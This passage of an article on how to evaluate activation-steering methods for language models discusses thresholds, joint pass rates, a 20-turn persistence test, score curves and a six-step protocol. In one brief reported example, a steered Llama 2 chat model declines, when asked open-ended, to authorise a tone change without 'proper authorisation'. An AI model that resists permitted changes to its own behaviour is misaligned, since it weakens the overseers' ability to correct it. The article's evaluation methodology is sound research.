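| Personality, Linear-AcT | +26% | +24% | +24% | +25% |

At a threshold of 90, Linear-AcT overtakes the paper's method on personality. But on Gemma-2-9B, Linear-AcT met the threshold at no steering strength for one of the five traits, so its average covers only the other four. A strict threshold can therefore improve a method's average by removing the target it handles worst. Counting a missing target as a failure would prevent this.

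On AxBench, thresholds removed many more targets. When Xenos and colleagues required at least 1.5 out of 2 for both fluency and instruction, 32 of the 50 concepts passed for every method and model. At 1.7, or 85%, no concept passed for all of them. This is a good reason to report AxBench without a threshold, as they do in their main results, but those results therefore have no minimum for relevance.

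### Joint pass rates and the 20-turn test

A joint pass rate is the share of responses that pass every check. It doesn't measure how well they pass, and it misses failures that no check covers.

Xenos and colleagues used a combined evaluation to test whether steering lasts through a conversation. They ran 30 conversations for each method with Qwen3-8B, using six opening prompts for each of five concepts. Each conversation continued with 19 fixed follow-ups that didn't name a subject, so the model had to get the topic from earlier turns. A reply passed if it scored at least 1 out of 2 for both concept and fluency. The table compares the first three turns with the last three.

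| Method | Concept | Fluency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their projection method | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Difference in means | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |

Relevance was not scored after the first turn, because the later messages depend on the conversation before them. The 80% score therefore covers only concept and fluency. A model that wrote a readable paragraph about islands at every turn, whatever the user asked, would score 100%. If 70% of the late replies answered the user, the share passing all three checks could be from 50% to 70%.

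The comparison with the system prompt is also uncertain. The last three turns contain 90 replies per method. Even if those replies were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the nine-point difference would run from about −3.5 to 21.5 points. The evidence that the paper's method outlasts the other steering methods is much stronger than the evidence that it outlasts a system prompt.

A judge could score relevance in later turns if it read the conversation so far, as the judge used by Liscio and colleagues does for coherence. It would need to assess separately whether the reply answers the latest message and whether it stays on the user's original subject. Suppose the model has drifted from eggs to trout and the user says "Can you give me an example?" An example about trout answers that message but is off the original subject, so scoring only the latest exchange would miss the drift.

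### Curves of one score against another

A curve covers the whole range of steering strengths, so the result doesn't depend on one chosen setting. The most useful curve plots concept against relevance, because it shows how much relevance the outputs lose as the concept gets stronger.

Published curves often use fluency instead of relevance. Xenos and colleagues plot concept against fluency for AxBench, although their judge also rated relevance. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) plots how often the concept appears and how fluent the output is at each strength. Text fluency held up to about 0.4 of the range, where the concept appeared most often, then collapsed. The judge wasn't given the prompts, so although 0.4 looks best on this curve, the curve can't show whether the text still answered them.

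Even a curve of average concept score against average relevance score can hide how individual responses scored. A point at (1, 1) could mean that every response scored 1 on both, or that half scored (2, 0) and half scored (0, 2). Plotting the joint pass rate at each steering strength would distinguish these cases.

Averaging over targets can also mislead. On the emotion test, the averaged curve for PCA lies well below the one for difference in means, yet PCA gets the higher final score at the 85 threshold. Xenos and colleagues explain that PCA's best strength varies more between emotions, so PCA gains more from choosing a separate strength for each emotion.

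### Open-ended answers and both directions

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should test steering on open-ended answers, take the model's confidence into account, make results comparable between behaviours and include a baseline. In one example, they steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards accepting changes to its programming. When they asked it to authorise a more formal tone and offered two choices, it picked "Yes". When they didn't offer choices, it said it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation. One example can't show how common this mismatch is, but it is a good reason not to rely on multiple-choice tests.

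Pres and colleagues measure how steering changes the likelihood of prewritten continuations. For 50 prompts, GPT-4 wrote some continuations that showed the target behaviour and some that opposed it. Among the quarter of samples where the unsteered model's preference was weakest, a vector for short-sighted choices lowered the score for opposing continuations by 0.05 and for matching ones by 0.02. Measuring only the gap between them, which widened, would make the vector look successful even though it hadn't promoted the behaviour. The researchers therefore report the two changes separately.

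If steering lowers the likelihood of both continuations, the model may have moved towards off-topic text, since both presumably respond to the prompt. But Pres and colleagues rescale the likelihoods separately with and without steering, which could remove much of a fall that affects every answer. The steered model also doesn't write anything in this test, so an evaluator still has to read responses it generates separately.

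Another way to test both directions is to reverse the vector's sign, as *From Stories to Features* does. If steering away from fishing reduces relevance as much as steering towards it, the cause is more likely to be the disturbance to the activations than the output shifting to fishing.

### A protocol in six steps

1. Run an unsteered baseline and a prompted baseline on the same open-ended prompts. Both are published practice: Xenos and colleagues report both baselines, while Wu and colleagues and Jørgensen and Hansen compare steering with prompting. Two additions are inferred. The prompt should tell the model to answer the question as well as include the concept, because AxBench's prompts allowed it not to answer. The evaluator should also count the prompts that the unsteered model answered and the steered model didn't, since those are the failures that steering probably caused.

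2. Choose the strength on separate prompts, as Wu and colleagues do. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, the researchers divide 16 openings into five groups and test each group at the strength that worked best on the other four. Xenos and colleagues cross-validate some settings but not the strength on AxBench. Choosing and testing on the same prompts tends to inflate the score. If 11 strengths were equally good and their averages varied independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best would look about 0.3 too high. Choosing by joint pass rate instead of coherence is an inference. In the earlier fishing example, it picks α = 4, where 60 of 100 responses answer the question and mention fishing.

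3. Score concept, fluency, relevance and responsiveness separately. Separate judge calls are published practice in AxBench, and they prevent one rating from influencing another. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also has separate rubrics for relevance and fluency. For responsiveness, Cowley and colleagues provide a suitable rubric: it asks whether the response attempts the task, and gives 1 out of 2 if it "misses the main ask" or drifts off topic. A pass should therefore require a 2. Scoring both relevance and responsiveness is inferred, but an example from Xenos and colleagues shows why it would help. Asked for a total profit percentage, their steered model wrote about the "accountability of each quarter's actions" and got full marks for instruction under the topic-only rubric. The reply stops at the length limit, so it's unclear whether an answer would have followed. A per-prompt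 checklist can make the responsiveness score more precise, and the wrong-prompt test can check the judge before the evaluator relies on it.

4. Have people review the disagreements, along with a random sample of the agreements. Xenos and colleagues used human ratings to validate their judge, but using them to correct its results is inferred. Suppose two judges disagree on 40 of 500 responses and pass the other 460. People find that 25 of the 40 are unresponsive, which suggests a failure rate of 5%. They then check 60 of the 460 and find three more. Scaled up, that is another 23 failures, and the estimate rises to 9.6%.

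5. Report the joint pass rate with a confidence interval, next to the separate pass rates. Xenos and colleagues publish a joint rate for two checks, and *From Stories to Features* includes 95% intervals across pairs of features. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), the researchers report how much each score varies between random seeds. Combining all four checks is inferred. The interval should reflect differences between concepts, because responses for one concept tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose an evaluator tests ten concepts with ten prompts each, and half the concepts pass 95% of the time and half 45%. The average is 70%. Treating the 100 responses as independent gives a margin of about 9 points either way, but treating the ten concepts as the sample gives about 19.

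6. Publish examples of failures. Xenos and colleagues print responses from eight conditions to the same prompt, with the scores, including the fluent reply about societal structures that ignored the profit question. They chose one representative prompt per benchmark, so the examples don't show how often each failure occurs. It would be more informative to print a random sample of each type of failure and state how many there were. This is also inferred. Readers could then see whether the responses that failed for relevance were about trout, or were sensible answers that the judge had misread.
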